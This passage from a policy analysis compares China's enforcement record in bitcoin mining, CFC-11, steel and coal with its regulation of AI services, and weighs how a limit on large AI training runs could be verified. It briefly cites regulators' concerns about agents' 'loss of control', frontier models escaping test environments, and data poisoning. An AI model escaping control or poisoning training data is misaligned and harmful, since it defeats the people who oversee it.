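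A dispute between the partners ended the scheme. In September 2018 Chuangshiji stopped paying Genesis Mining, accused it of late utility payments, and began sending the mining income to its own accounts. Genesis Mining sued the next year. According to people familiar with the case who spoke to The Block, local officials protected Chuangshiji's owner, Lin Qingxing, until the German company got its embassy involved. The case reached the Supreme Court, which ordered the return of nearly half a million graphics cards, and the attention exposed what the centre was really doing. As with CFC-11, foreigners had brought the matter to Beijing's notice. The Block suggests that the outcome might have been different if the customer had been Chinese.

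In November 2021 the Party expelled Xiao, the first official to lose his membership over corruption linked to cryptocurrency mining, according to Wang's *China accuses digital economy promoter of crypto-linked corruption*. Caixin Global (2023) reports that a Hangzhou court sentenced him to life in prison in August 2023 for bribery and abuse of power. He had taken more than 125 million yuan in bribes. The court also confiscated all his personal property and stripped him of his political rights for life, according to The Block's *China sentences former party official to life in prison for crypto mining*.

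Other officials could easily conclude that Xiao was punished for sheltering a miner, and Beijing encouraged them to by putting the story on national television. But ForkLog dates the bribes from 2008 to 2021, and bitcoin did not exist until 2009, so at least some of the money had nothing to do with mining. Xiao also did most of his work for the company before the ban, when the state only discouraged such projects. The case is good evidence of how a city can hide a large site, but weak evidence of what happens to a county official who ignores a small one today.

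### A smaller industry underground

The ban removed the open industry within weeks. Companies could no longer run mining centres with a thousand staff and daily tours. Few of Beijing's orders on steel or coal worked as fast. It helped that mining firms, unlike steelmakers, could move their equipment abroad. Kazakhstan had 18 percent of the world's hashrate by August 2021, and the American share more than doubled between April and August.

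For the same reason, the ban did little to reduce mining worldwide. Cambridge cites research suggesting that bitcoin's environmental footprint got worse after the miners left China. If a country wants to reduce an activity worldwide, and not just in China, such a ban would help much less than the figures for China suggest.

Substantial bitcoin mining continues in China despite the ban. Chinese hashrate grew by about a third between September 2021 and January 2022, when the ban was in full force. In December 2025, the bitcoin network was using electricity at a rate of 190 terawatt-hours a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026). If Chinese machines are as efficient as the average, they use about 20 terawatt-hours a year to produce the 115 EH/s that Hashrate Index attributes to them. That is a steady 2.3 gigawatts, or the output of two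 large nuclear reactors. Older machines would need more.

China's share has still fallen by about three quarters since April 2021, if Cambridge's figure can be compared with Luxor's. Some of that decline would have happened without a ban, as the share was already shrinking. Beijing probably knows roughly how much mining remains, since the estimates are public, but not where it is. Cambridge reports that underground miners favour small, scattered sites and power from outside the main grid, so a check of the grid's biggest customers would miss many of them. Beijing may also care less now that the most visible mining has gone.

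### Mining sites and AI training sites

Bitcoin mining is unusually easy to scatter because the machines don't need to communicate with one another. Each machine gets a small task from a mining pool and sends back an answer, so a miner can divide ten thousand of them among fifty sheds and lose very little. Training a large AI model is different because thousands of chips each do part of one calculation and must keep exchanging results. Slow links leave expensive chips idle, so developers normally put them in a few very large buildings with fast connections, which are much easier to find than sheds. If engineers learn to train the largest models across many small sites, inspectors will lose some of that advantage.

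AI sites are also harder to set up and move. The Energy Mag, a trade publication, reports that mining machines can run in basic buildings and tolerate interruptions, while AI servers generally need better networking and cooling, more reliable power and far more capital. Although miners already have land and electricity, only about 10 percent of those in Cambridge's latest survey had given any of their power to AI or similar computing, and they named cost as the main obstacle. A miner who hears that inspectors are coming can also switch off at once and lose only a few hours' income. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, told Philpot that AI sites can't yet power down like that.

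In other ways AI training is harder to police. A mining machine such as the S9 has only one use, so an inspector who finds a room full of them knows they are for mining. AI chips do many kinds of lawful work, and an inspector would have to know what they are calculating to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. Fuzhou passed off half a million graphics cards as a supercomputing project, and a city that wanted to shelter an AI developer could make a similar claim that was closer to the truth. The developer could also rent chips in another country without moving any hardware.

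A bitcoin miner has to keep running to keep earning, so inspectors get a new chance to catch him every month. A training run ends, often within a few months, and the developer can then copy the finished model onto a few disks. AI training also has no public total like bitcoin's hashrate, which visibly collapsed in June 2021 regardless of what miners or the Chinese government reported. Without one, outsiders have no comparable way to see that a developer has stopped a training run or secretly started one.

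## How China enforces its rules on AI developers

AI training leaves no public trace comparable to bitcoin's hashrate, but China publishes lists of AI services. Since 2023, companies have had to file a generative AI service, such as a chatbot or an image generator, with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering it to the public. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed this filing, 446 of them that year (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The total reached 796 by the end of February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*). Another 72 followed in March and April (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*), bringing the total to 868.

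### How many companies a promise would bind

The number of companies Beijing would have to control depends heavily on what it had promised to limit.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Generative AI companies founded in the first half of 2026 | 55,000 |
| Companies with a generative tool in the CAC's algorithm registry, April 2025 | about 2,353 |
| Generative AI services filed by the end of April 2026 | 868 |
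| Companies that had released a model with at least 2 trillion parameters, October 2026 | 3 |
| Companies that had released a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, October 2026 | 0 |

The first figure comes from MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*. The second comes from Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*, which uses a spreadsheet that the research firm Trivium China compiled for *Seeking the next DeepSeek*.

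Even the count of 868 filed services is much higher than the number of companies that train large models. One company can file several services, and the state-owned Inspur group has seven. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian studied more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025 and notes that the models counted as "developed" include existing open-source models that a company has only adjusted for its own purposes. Private companies filed most of them. State-owned companies, universities and hospitals mostly built narrower tools, such as a model for civil engineers.

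The last two rows use thresholds from a technology export rule that Beijing proposed in October 2026. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and operations are the calculations performed during training. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), four Chinese models had at least 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai had models near or above 1 trillion and could well pass 2 trillion with their next releases. The largest known Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold for operations.

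These are outside estimates and cover only released models. ByteDance, which runs China's most popular chatbot, is not among the companies ChinaTalk names here, either because its models are smaller or because it hasn't published their size. Still, a limit on the largest models would apply to perhaps ten companies in the next year or two, compared with the thousands of foam makers and the hundreds of induction-furnace companies.

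The companies are also close together. Qian finds that Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for over 80 percent of the models that companies develop and deploy. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) claims more than 200 filed models for the capital alone, or 30 percent of the national total. (It also claims 35 percent of models and applications combined. That doesn't quite fit the national figures, on which its 147 applications were 34 percent of the total, since a combined share can't be higher than both of its parts.)

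It is harder to tell how far computing power is concentrated in the leading companies. The registry lists each tool's name, company, province and purpose, but not the chips it relies on. Model size is only a rough guide, because a company with few chips can build a model with many parameters and use only a small part of it for each task. Companies also rent computing power from one another, so a limit on training might have to apply to data centre owners as well as developers.

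### How a chatbot gets approved

China required companies to register algorithms before it had chatbots. Rules that took effect in March 2022 covered services that recommend videos, news or goods, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). Companies could file up to ten working days after launch, so the registry recorded services that were already online. The Interim Measures of 2023 extended the filing duty to generative AI. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from anyone who provides a generative service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people.

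In practice the CAC added a second, much tougher procedure. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reconstructed the process from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. A company first files its algorithm, which is largely a formality. If the product is open to the public, the company then files the model. It submits its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and a report on its own safety tests. It also creates accounts so that the provincial CAC office can try the model before launch.

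If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. A WIRED article excerpted in Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom* reports that developers must show how they avoid 31 categories of risk, from age discrimination to "violating core socialist values". The provincial office then forwards the application to the central CAC for final approval. Qian estimates that the whole process usually takes two to five months. Once the service is online, it must display its filing number prominently.

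*Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same double procedure, in which the algorithm goes to the central CAC and the generative service to the provincial one. Some lawyers Bit Wise interviewed said the provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said the offices only passed on the documents. Practice may differ by province, and it changed from month to month.

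Scholars have disagreed about whether this is a registry or a licensing system. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' view that many companies only had to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan argued that regulators used the process as a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's evidence favours Sheehan. A company can't formally fail, but it can be stuck in revisions for a long time, and the government publishes only the successes. (The Chinese tech outlet 36kr counted 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45 percent had registered. Universities and other research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them.)

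The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has power over developers because it can keep a model offline until it is satisfied. So far it has used that power mainly to control the content models produce. The lawyers all expected political and other content to matter most in the tests, though there is no official account of what the testers ask.

Applications that run on someone else's filed model skip this process and register with the local CAC office instead. By the end of April 2026, 530 had done so. The simpler registration probably keeps the CAC's workload manageable. In 2024, when 190 models had completed the filing, one lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was already struggling to keep up. In 2025 it processed an average of 37 models a month.

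If a company skips the filing, local offices can have its app taken down or summon its managers for a reprimand. The CAC's published reports on its 2026 campaign count removals and suspended accounts but mention no fines, so it's harder than it is for foam to compare the cost of a violation with the cost of compliance. For a company that depends on a public app, removal is probably worse than most fines. Prison is also possible, at least for offenses involving pornography. In January 2026 a court heard the appeal in China's first case of an AI service provider sentenced for such an offense, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (January 2026).

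### What companies can do without filing

The filing duty applies to services offered to the public in China. According to Qian, the registry doesn't cover AI that a company uses internally, unreleased research (including military research), or services abroad. A developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it to write its own software or speed up its own research without telling the CAC.

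The review also comes too late to enforce a limit on training. A company has to finish a model before submitting it, so the training run is over by the time an official logs in to the test account. The CAC could then keep the public from using the model, but the company would still have it.

The registry also shows little about new versions of models. It lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, "DeepSeek". The rules provided for companies to refile when they updated a model, but Qian finds that only a few did, in 2022 and 2023. A company could replace its chatbot's model with one trained with ten times the computing power, and the public record would look the same. The CAC may know more than it publishes, since Bit Wise reports that officials stay in touch with companies after launch.

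Enforcing a promise to limit training would need a different system that required companies to report a large training run before it began and gave somebody the right to check the data centre. The existing registry would help with reporting, because it has given the CAC a working relationship with nearly every company that might attempt such a run.

### The campaign of 2026

The CAC, like the environment ministry, relies on campaigns. *China TMT*, published by the law firm Bird & Bird, described AI enforcement as significantly more intense in the last two months of 2025. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against AI abuses. The first on its list was failure to file a model. Others included weak content filters, missing labels on AI-generated material, and "data poisoning", or planting false or harmful material where AI systems will pick it up.

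By early July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). They had also deleted over 6 million pieces of content, dealt with 26,000 accounts, and taken down nine open-source datasets. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* reports that the authorities had removed the 14,000 products, though Xinhua's wording could also cover milder measures.

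That is ten times the number of services and applications on the CAC's own lists, about 1,400 at the end of April. The comparison is loose, because one filed model can power thousands of agents, and the CAC doesn't say how many products were in trouble for not filing. Many may have had a different fault. But it suggests that a large informal industry had grown up around the registered one in less than three years.

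A second phase turned to false information, impersonation and harm to minors. By 2 September it had dealt with 49,000 accounts but only 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The drop in products from 14,000 to 2,400 doesn't show that compliance had improved, because unfiled models were no longer among the campaign's stated targets.

App stores may keep pressure on developers after inspectors move on. Huawei now checks whether the developer of a generative AI app has filed it before listing it, and Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo have also tightened their checks and re-examined apps already on sale. Beijing used scrap dealers and banks in much the same way against the illegal steel furnaces. A few large companies with a lot to lose can police thousands of small ones, but app stores can't check websites or models that a company never offers to anyone.

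The CAC has described how the five leading provinces carried out enforcement. Beijing combined companies' self-checks with patrols and technical screening. Zhejiang, home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, focused on models and their training data. Jiangsu opened a channel for tip-offs, and Guangdong sent officials on site and summoned companies. Shanghai wrote separate requirements for different kinds of platform. The CAC described these differences in method but published no figures by province, so outsiders cannot tell whether one province is stricter than another. It did not give a comparable description of the other provinces, which have fewer models and perhaps less experienced officials.

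According to *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Beijing-based group Concordia AI reached a harsher judgment in its 2025 report, *State of AI Safety in China*. It found enforcement by the CAC and the science ministry to be campaign-style, "selective and uneven". The post gives only these few words, so it isn't clear which rules or places Concordia had in mind. The figures for 2026 fit the description "campaign-style" well, but they can't show whether enforcement is uneven.

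### When the biggest companies obeyed early

The large companies behaved very differently from the owners of those 14,000 products. In April 2026 the CAC issued rules for AI services that imitate human personalities, to take effect on 15 July. Users of Chinese chatbots had long been able to create a virtual boyfriend, therapist or pop star with a few lines of text. Under the rules, a provider must warn against excessive use and step in when a user seems addicted. It may not foster dependence that crowds out real relationships, or train models on sensitive conversations.

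The rules allow companion services to continue, but the biggest companies withdrew theirs without anyone having to inspect them first. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* on 5 July that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling customised personas. Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so in June, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. Alibaba's Qwen was to drop its human-like agents on 10 July, and ByteDance's Doubao, which has over 300 million monthly users, was to follow on 15 July.

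Regulation may not be the only reason Doubao and Qwen shut down their personalized agents. Doubao told its users that the reason was a "product adjustment". *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry observer who said the companies may also have wanted to spend less on a feature that earned little. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that Doubao's notice also directed users to a separate companion app, so ByteDance may have been moving the risky business away from its main product rather than giving it up.

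For a chatbot that people mostly use for other things, deleting the feature was also simpler than following the new rules. Under the December 2025 draft, as summarised in *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026), a provider would have to detect severe distress, sometimes alert a user's relatives, and file a security assessment with the provincial office at launch and again on reaching a million registered users.

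Other websites and platforms continued to host AI agents with sexually explicit profiles or dialogue, and the CAC included some of them in its September list of offenders. The owner of a small companion site can close it and open another, and so has less to lose than a company with hundreds of millions of users, which has a brand and a long relationship with the regulator to protect.

Beijing can also enforce its rules on a company that has left the country. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. ChinaTalk reports that a security review led by the planning commission got the deal reversed. Enforcement was about as easy as it can be, because the case involved a single company and a public transaction. But a limit on the largest training runs would also involve companies of this kind, which Beijing knows by name. None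 of these cases shows whether such companies would obey an order that hurt their main business and that they could break in secret.

### Cities that pay for models

Local governments have strong reasons to want AI companies, and they pay to attract them. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward for filing models from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025, according to Qian. Dozens of cities in the five leading provinces offer between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each filing, and Hangzhou offers 50 million for some foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build. Xuhui's reward is worth about $715,000, more than the roughly $535,000 that MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, reported spending to rent the computing power for training its M1 model.

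Cities also subsidise computing directly. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) invites companies to apply for three kinds of voucher, which help pay for rented computing power, the use of other companies' models, and training data respectively. The seller may not be an affiliate of the buyer, presumably to stop companies from collecting subsidies on sales to themselves. In July 2026 Hangzhou and Xiamen published draft regulations to promote the AI industry, and Wuhan drafted measures to support AI agents, according to Merits & Tree's July issue.

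Qian suspects that some developers file models mainly to get these rewards, and worries about waste at a time when many local governments are short of money. Local leaders cite the number of filed models as a sign of innovation, which gives them a numerical target.

This competition helps Beijing get AI companies to register. A county gained nothing when a foam workshop registered, but a district can list a local company's model filing in its annual report. Cities therefore want AI companies to register, which may partly explain why filings have grown so fast. The competition might also make a provincial office reluctant to hold up a local company's model, especially in Shanghai, where the same city government gives out the vouchers. That is a guess, since the CAC doesn't publish how often each office sends a model back.

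A limit on training would set the two interests against each other, because the city would have to help stop work it had been paying for. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes a hypothetical case in which a developer becomes a "regional champion" and local officials protect it by delaying inspections and softening its safety reports. The post cites the strong backing that iFlytek, an AI company, has in Anhui province as the kind of relationship that could lead to this.

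But the post's scenario is hypothetical, supported by an analogy with Hebei and Shandong, where local governments under-reported smog. The post gives no example of officials hiding an AI developer's violations, nor do Qian's study of the registry and the CAC's reports on its campaign. The nearest documented case is the disguised bitcoin mine in Fuzhou, which did not involve an AI developer.

The analogy is reasonable on motive, since a leading AI company brings a city more prestige than any steel mill. It is weaker on opportunity, because the companies that matter most are in the country's richest and most closely watched cities, and the central CAC has the final say on their models. A city could more easily hide something the CAC doesn't ask about, which at present includes training.

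### Safety duties for the most powerful models

China still has no general AI law. Caixin reported on 4 November 2026 that the government would speed up work on comprehensive legislation, a day after a planning commission official spoke about AI at a press conference. The commission had said much the same in July. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. Singh (2025), in *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection*, reported that the draft amendment supported AI research and called for better risk monitoring and safety oversight. These are aims for the government, so it would be hard to find a developer in breach of them.

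The most specific safety rules concern AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. They told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. A mandatory national standard on agent safety is in preparation. In September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned of frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. So Chinese regulators are thinking about more than censorship. But a standard for agents would govern how a system behaves, so a company could meet it with a model of any size.

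Other proposals focus more on content. Draft data rules published in late November would bar AI companies from generating material that harms national security or conflicts with mainstream values, and would reduce the liability of companies that took reasonable precautions, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026).

Voluntary promises have been no more effective. Some Chinese developers signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024, but none had fulfilled them when AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* was published. Companies in other countries also had a mixed record. DeepSeek did not join a second round of commitments. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has gone further than most, publishing a plan for managing frontier risks and the results of its own tests.

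Of China's proposals, the one on exports comes closest to a rule on large models. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that has at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures. While the ministries consider the comments, companies already have to register such exports in advance.

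China's commerce ministry said its planned export controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. ChinaTalk thinks the rules on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property. Both could be true, but the exemptions fit the second explanation better. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and exports involving open-source AI would get streamlined procedures such as automatic licensing, even though anyone can download an open model and misuse it.

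The thresholds would be useful in any agreement about training, since companies would have to work out which of their models cross them. ChinaTalk warns that a developer could design a model with just under 2 trillion parameters, though staying just under a limit on operations would be harder. But the licence would apply only when the technology leaves China. A company could train a model far above both thresholds and use it in China without applying to the commerce ministry for a licence.

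## What the cases imply for a Chinese promise on AI

China has no limit on AI training, so the evidence on how well Beijing could enforce one has to come from other industries and from its milder rules on AI services. The table compares six cases. Detection time runs from the ban or the start of the violation, whichever came later, until the violation became known outside the locality.

| | CFC-11 in foam | Induction-furnace steel | Tangshan mills, 2021 | Coal mines over their limits, 2025 | Bitcoin mining | AI services, 2026 |
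|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | over 3,500 foam makers, not all violators | over 600 companies | 4 mills caught | 15 mines caught in Inner Mongolia | unknown | over 14,000 products |
| Profit from violating | about 1,000 yuan per tonne of gas | sales of banned steel, almost untaxed | normal output on smog days | 18 or more days' extra coal in six months | mining income | no review lasting months |
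| Local benefit | small | some jobs, little tax | many jobs, much tax | many jobs, much tax | jobs at large sites before the ban | prestige, though cities also pay for filing |
| Central priority | low until 2018 | high only from late 2016 | high | changes with the coal supply | high in 2021, unclear since | high |
| Who detected it | foreign scientists, then a charity | inspectors | the environment minister | local authorities, on Beijing's orders | foreign researchers | the CAC |
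| Time to detection | about 5 years | about 16 years, though local officials knew | days | about 6 months | about a year | up to 3 years |
| Result of the crackdown | eastern China's emissions down by two thirds | 120 million tonnes of capacity closed, some restarts | 47 people jailed, similar fraud elsewhere in 2023 | short suspensions, a brief fall in output | China's share of world mining down from 46% to about 12% | many products removed, remainder unknown |

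The number of firms is a poor predictor of compliance. Tangshan's mills were few, registered and close to the capital, yet they falsified their records. Foam makers all over eastern China, however, gave up CFC-11 within about a year of the exposure of its illegal use. The small number of mills did make inspection and prosecution easier, because a minister could visit four on one trip and courts could work out who had tampered with the instruments.

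The cost of obeying seems to have mattered more. Foam workshops could obey and stay in business, and counties lost little tax when induction furnaces closed. A large mill or coal mine that obeyed lost sales to its neighbours, and in both industries violations returned after each enforcement drive. Coal mine owners could also expect Beijing to change its policy. Violations lasted longest where nobody was measuring independently, or where the people who knew had no reason to tell Beijing.

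These patterns are suggestive at best, because the table has more features than cases and several of the features changed together. Beijing tended to raise a problem's priority, send inspectors and increase penalties at about the same time.

The cases also cannot give a failure rate, because each became known only when something went wrong and somebody noticed. A rule that Chinese firms obey produces no court judgment or scientific paper. If firms had broken six of Beijing's orders to industry over these years, a collection of those six cases would look the same whether Beijing had issued ten orders or 600. Even under the ozone treaty, the licensed chemical producers seem mostly to have done what the government promised.

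These cases are not evidence that China enforces its rules worse than other countries do, because none of them has a foreign equivalent to compare it with. Detection was also uneven, since a country with no monitoring station downwind would have appeared compliant whatever its factories were doing.

### How AI differs from foam and steel

A limit on the largest models would at first apply to perhaps ten companies, and Beijing knows all of them by name. These companies train their models in large data centres, so an inspector could start looking for undeclared ones by checking electricity bills.

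Beijing also cares more about AI than it ever did about blowing agents. According to the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Donald Trump in November 2026 that the two countries should work to "ensure that AI remains under human control". When the head of the Party speaks about a subject, a city's Party secretary knows that failing on it could end their career. The big developers seem to listen too, judging by how quickly ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew their chatbot personas.

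But a leading AI developer is more like a Tangshan steel mill than a foam workshop, because its city would lose a great deal if Beijing halted the developer's most valuable project.

The number of companies able to break a limit will also grow as training gets cheaper. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a developer could reach the ability the negotiators had worried about with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, fewer than the largest known Chinese runs already use. The negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would cover more companies, including some that had never dealt with the regulator. The halving rate is an assumption, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists progress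 in algorithms among the core difficulties in checking any such agreement.

Punishment also achieves less with AI. Inspectors can dismantle a furnace, but they can't be sure of finding every copy of a trained model's parameters, or weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. This could work for a developer that wants to keep its model secret, but not for weights that have already been published for anyone to download.

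A Chinese promise on AI is also open to doubt because Beijing has a great deal to gain from leading in AI, whereas it had almost nothing to gain from CFC-11. It might sign a limit sincerely, then change its mind when a Chinese company came close to something valuable. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that lawmakers in both the United States and China seem to be backing away from ambitious rules for large models, for fear of falling behind each other. Chinese officials who expect the race to continue can point to Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who said after the November summit that American developers needed to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

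Most of the reasons to think Beijing could enforce a limit on AI are based on the industry as it is in 2026, while most of the reasons for doubt are based on where AI seems to be heading. If training became cheaper, hundreds of obscure companies would be able to break a limit that only a handful of famous ones can break now, which is closer to the situation Beijing faced with foam. Beijing might then be able to enforce an agreement in its first year but not by its fifth, even if the government remained just as sincere.

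### Why a guarantee is harder than high average compliance

Suppose each developer has a 99 percent chance of keeping a limit, and that one developer's behaviour has no connection with another's. The chance that *n* developers all keep it is:

*0.99 × 0.99 × … (n times) = 0.99ⁿ*

| Developers | Chance that all comply | Expected number of violators |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
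| 50 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 2 |

Average compliance is 99 percent in every row, which most regulators would consider very good. But a government that guaranteed that all 200 developers would comply would probably break its promise. To bring the chance of full compliance back up to 0.95, each of the 200 would need a risk of violation of about 1 in 3,900. The risk also accumulates over time. If the 99 percent applies to a single year, five developers over ten years are equivalent to fifty developers in one year, so the chance that none of them breaks the limit in that time is only 0.61.

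Real developers don't act independently, though. They answer to the same regulator, compete for the same chips and watch one another. Some of Tangshan's steelmakers warned each other about the minister's inspection, and foam makers in several provinces stopped using CFC-11 at about the same time. If one developer cheated and got away with it, the others would have less reason to comply.

In an extreme case, enforcement works perfectly in 99 years out of 100 and collapses completely in the other one. Each developer still complies with probability 0.99, but the chance that all of them comply is now also 0.99, whether there are 5 or 200. In the year enforcement collapses, they all violate at once.

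The connection could also run the other way. If rivals' restraint makes cheating more rewarding, violations may come from one developer at a time, and with 200 developers there could be a violator every single year although each of them complies 99 percent of the time. With five developers this can't happen, because five risks of 0.01 add up to at most 0.05. The chance of full compliance for five developers therefore lies between 0.95 and 0.99, however their behaviour is connected, while for 200 it could be anything from 0 to 0.99. That is a strong argument for an agreement that covers few companies. (The 0.99 itself is invented. Nobody knows how reliably Chinese developers, or any others, would obey a limit on training.)

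For the ozone layer, the difference between 99 and 100 percent compliance hardly matters. The damage grows with the tonnes emitted, so if Beijing had stopped only half of the illegal foam production, it would have prevented roughly half of the harm. Even five years of undetected violations probably set back the ozone layer's recovery by only about a year.

Some of the harm from AI adds up in a similar way. A campaign that removes nine out of ten fraudulent chatbots probably prevents most of the fraud. But Baker and colleagues mainly worry about other dangers, such as AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain or that escapes human control. A single system might be enough for either, even if 199 out of 200 developers followed the rules.

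A violation need not lead to catastrophe. A model trained with slightly more computing than the rules allow is probably about as dangerous as one trained with slightly less, and Scher and Thiergart say only that the size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for risk. Suppose 1 violation in 100 ended in disaster. With 200 independent developers, the chance of at least one violation would be 87 percent, but the chance of disaster would be about 2 percent. Negotiators can widen this gap by setting the limit well below the level they fear, but that would forbid more harmless work and give more companies a reason to cheat.

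### A substitute for air samples

Outsiders detected the illegal CFC-11 emissions because the gas drifted out of China. AI training releases nothing comparable, so outsiders would need another source of information that neither a company nor a city government can alter.

Chips are probably the best thing to track. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking them from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and training across many linked sites may become practical. This resembles metering the sixteen plants that produce the raw material for CFC-11. If factories made a million chips and inspectors can find only 900,000, the other 100,000 have to be accounted for.

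Outsiders can do this most easily while China buys its chips abroad, since an American exporter knows how many it has shipped. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they are allowed to buy, because they were trying to build their own supply. He thought they were probably many years behind. If they catch up, foreigners will know much less about how many chips China has, unless Beijing lets them into its chip factories. A count of the chips inside China would also miss any that Chinese companies still rent in other countries, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict that same month.

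Finding the chips doesn't show what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the owner of a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, inspectors check the register, and the owner then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

Ruling out a forbidden run is much harder across a whole country. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the H200's rated speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.9 million chip-days. A data centre with 50,000 such chips has 4.5 million chip-days in a 90-day quarter, so inspectors could rule out a forbidden run there by accounting for a little over a third of those chip-days. A country with a million such chips has 90 million chip-days in a quarter, and if developers could combine chips from many sites, inspectors would have to account for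 almost 97 percent of them. Scher and Thiergart think it may be necessary to monitor even fairly small data centres for this reason.

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts for their working paper, say a verifier has to confirm both that a country described its declared computing accurately and that it left no large amount of computing undeclared. They propose six largely independent ways of doing this, which they call layers. The last column below is an inference from their descriptions.

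| Layer | How it would work | Who in China would have to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | chip makers, and owners of older chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | data centre owners |
| Analog sensors | Instruments such as power meters show how much computing took place, and secure computers repeat parts of the declared work | data centre owners |
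| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | employees, and officials who leave them alone |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | employers and the government |
| National intelligence | Foreign agencies gather information through spies and intercepted communications | nobody officially |

Baker and colleagues think any one of these methods, fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own, but few are ready. They expect that a determined country could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but it's unclear how well they would work. Hebei's scheme for reporting illegal steel capacity is a warning, because it sends each tip back to the local government. Baker and colleagues do discuss how to protect whistleblowers from state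 suppression.

Physical inspection could begin almost immediately if governments agreed to it. Scher and Thiergart describe international inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They argue that such access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. They also propose restricting how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips. The chips could still answer users' questions, which requires moving little data, but could not efficiently join a large training run elsewhere. Inspectors could check this restriction without seeing a company's code.

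Both papers focus on cheating by governments. Scher and Thiergart assume that states will be heavily involved in the main AI projects and that well-resourced state actors will do the evading. They do not cover enforcement, and they leave domestic regulation, where opponents would be less capable, to future work. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which excludes small developers.

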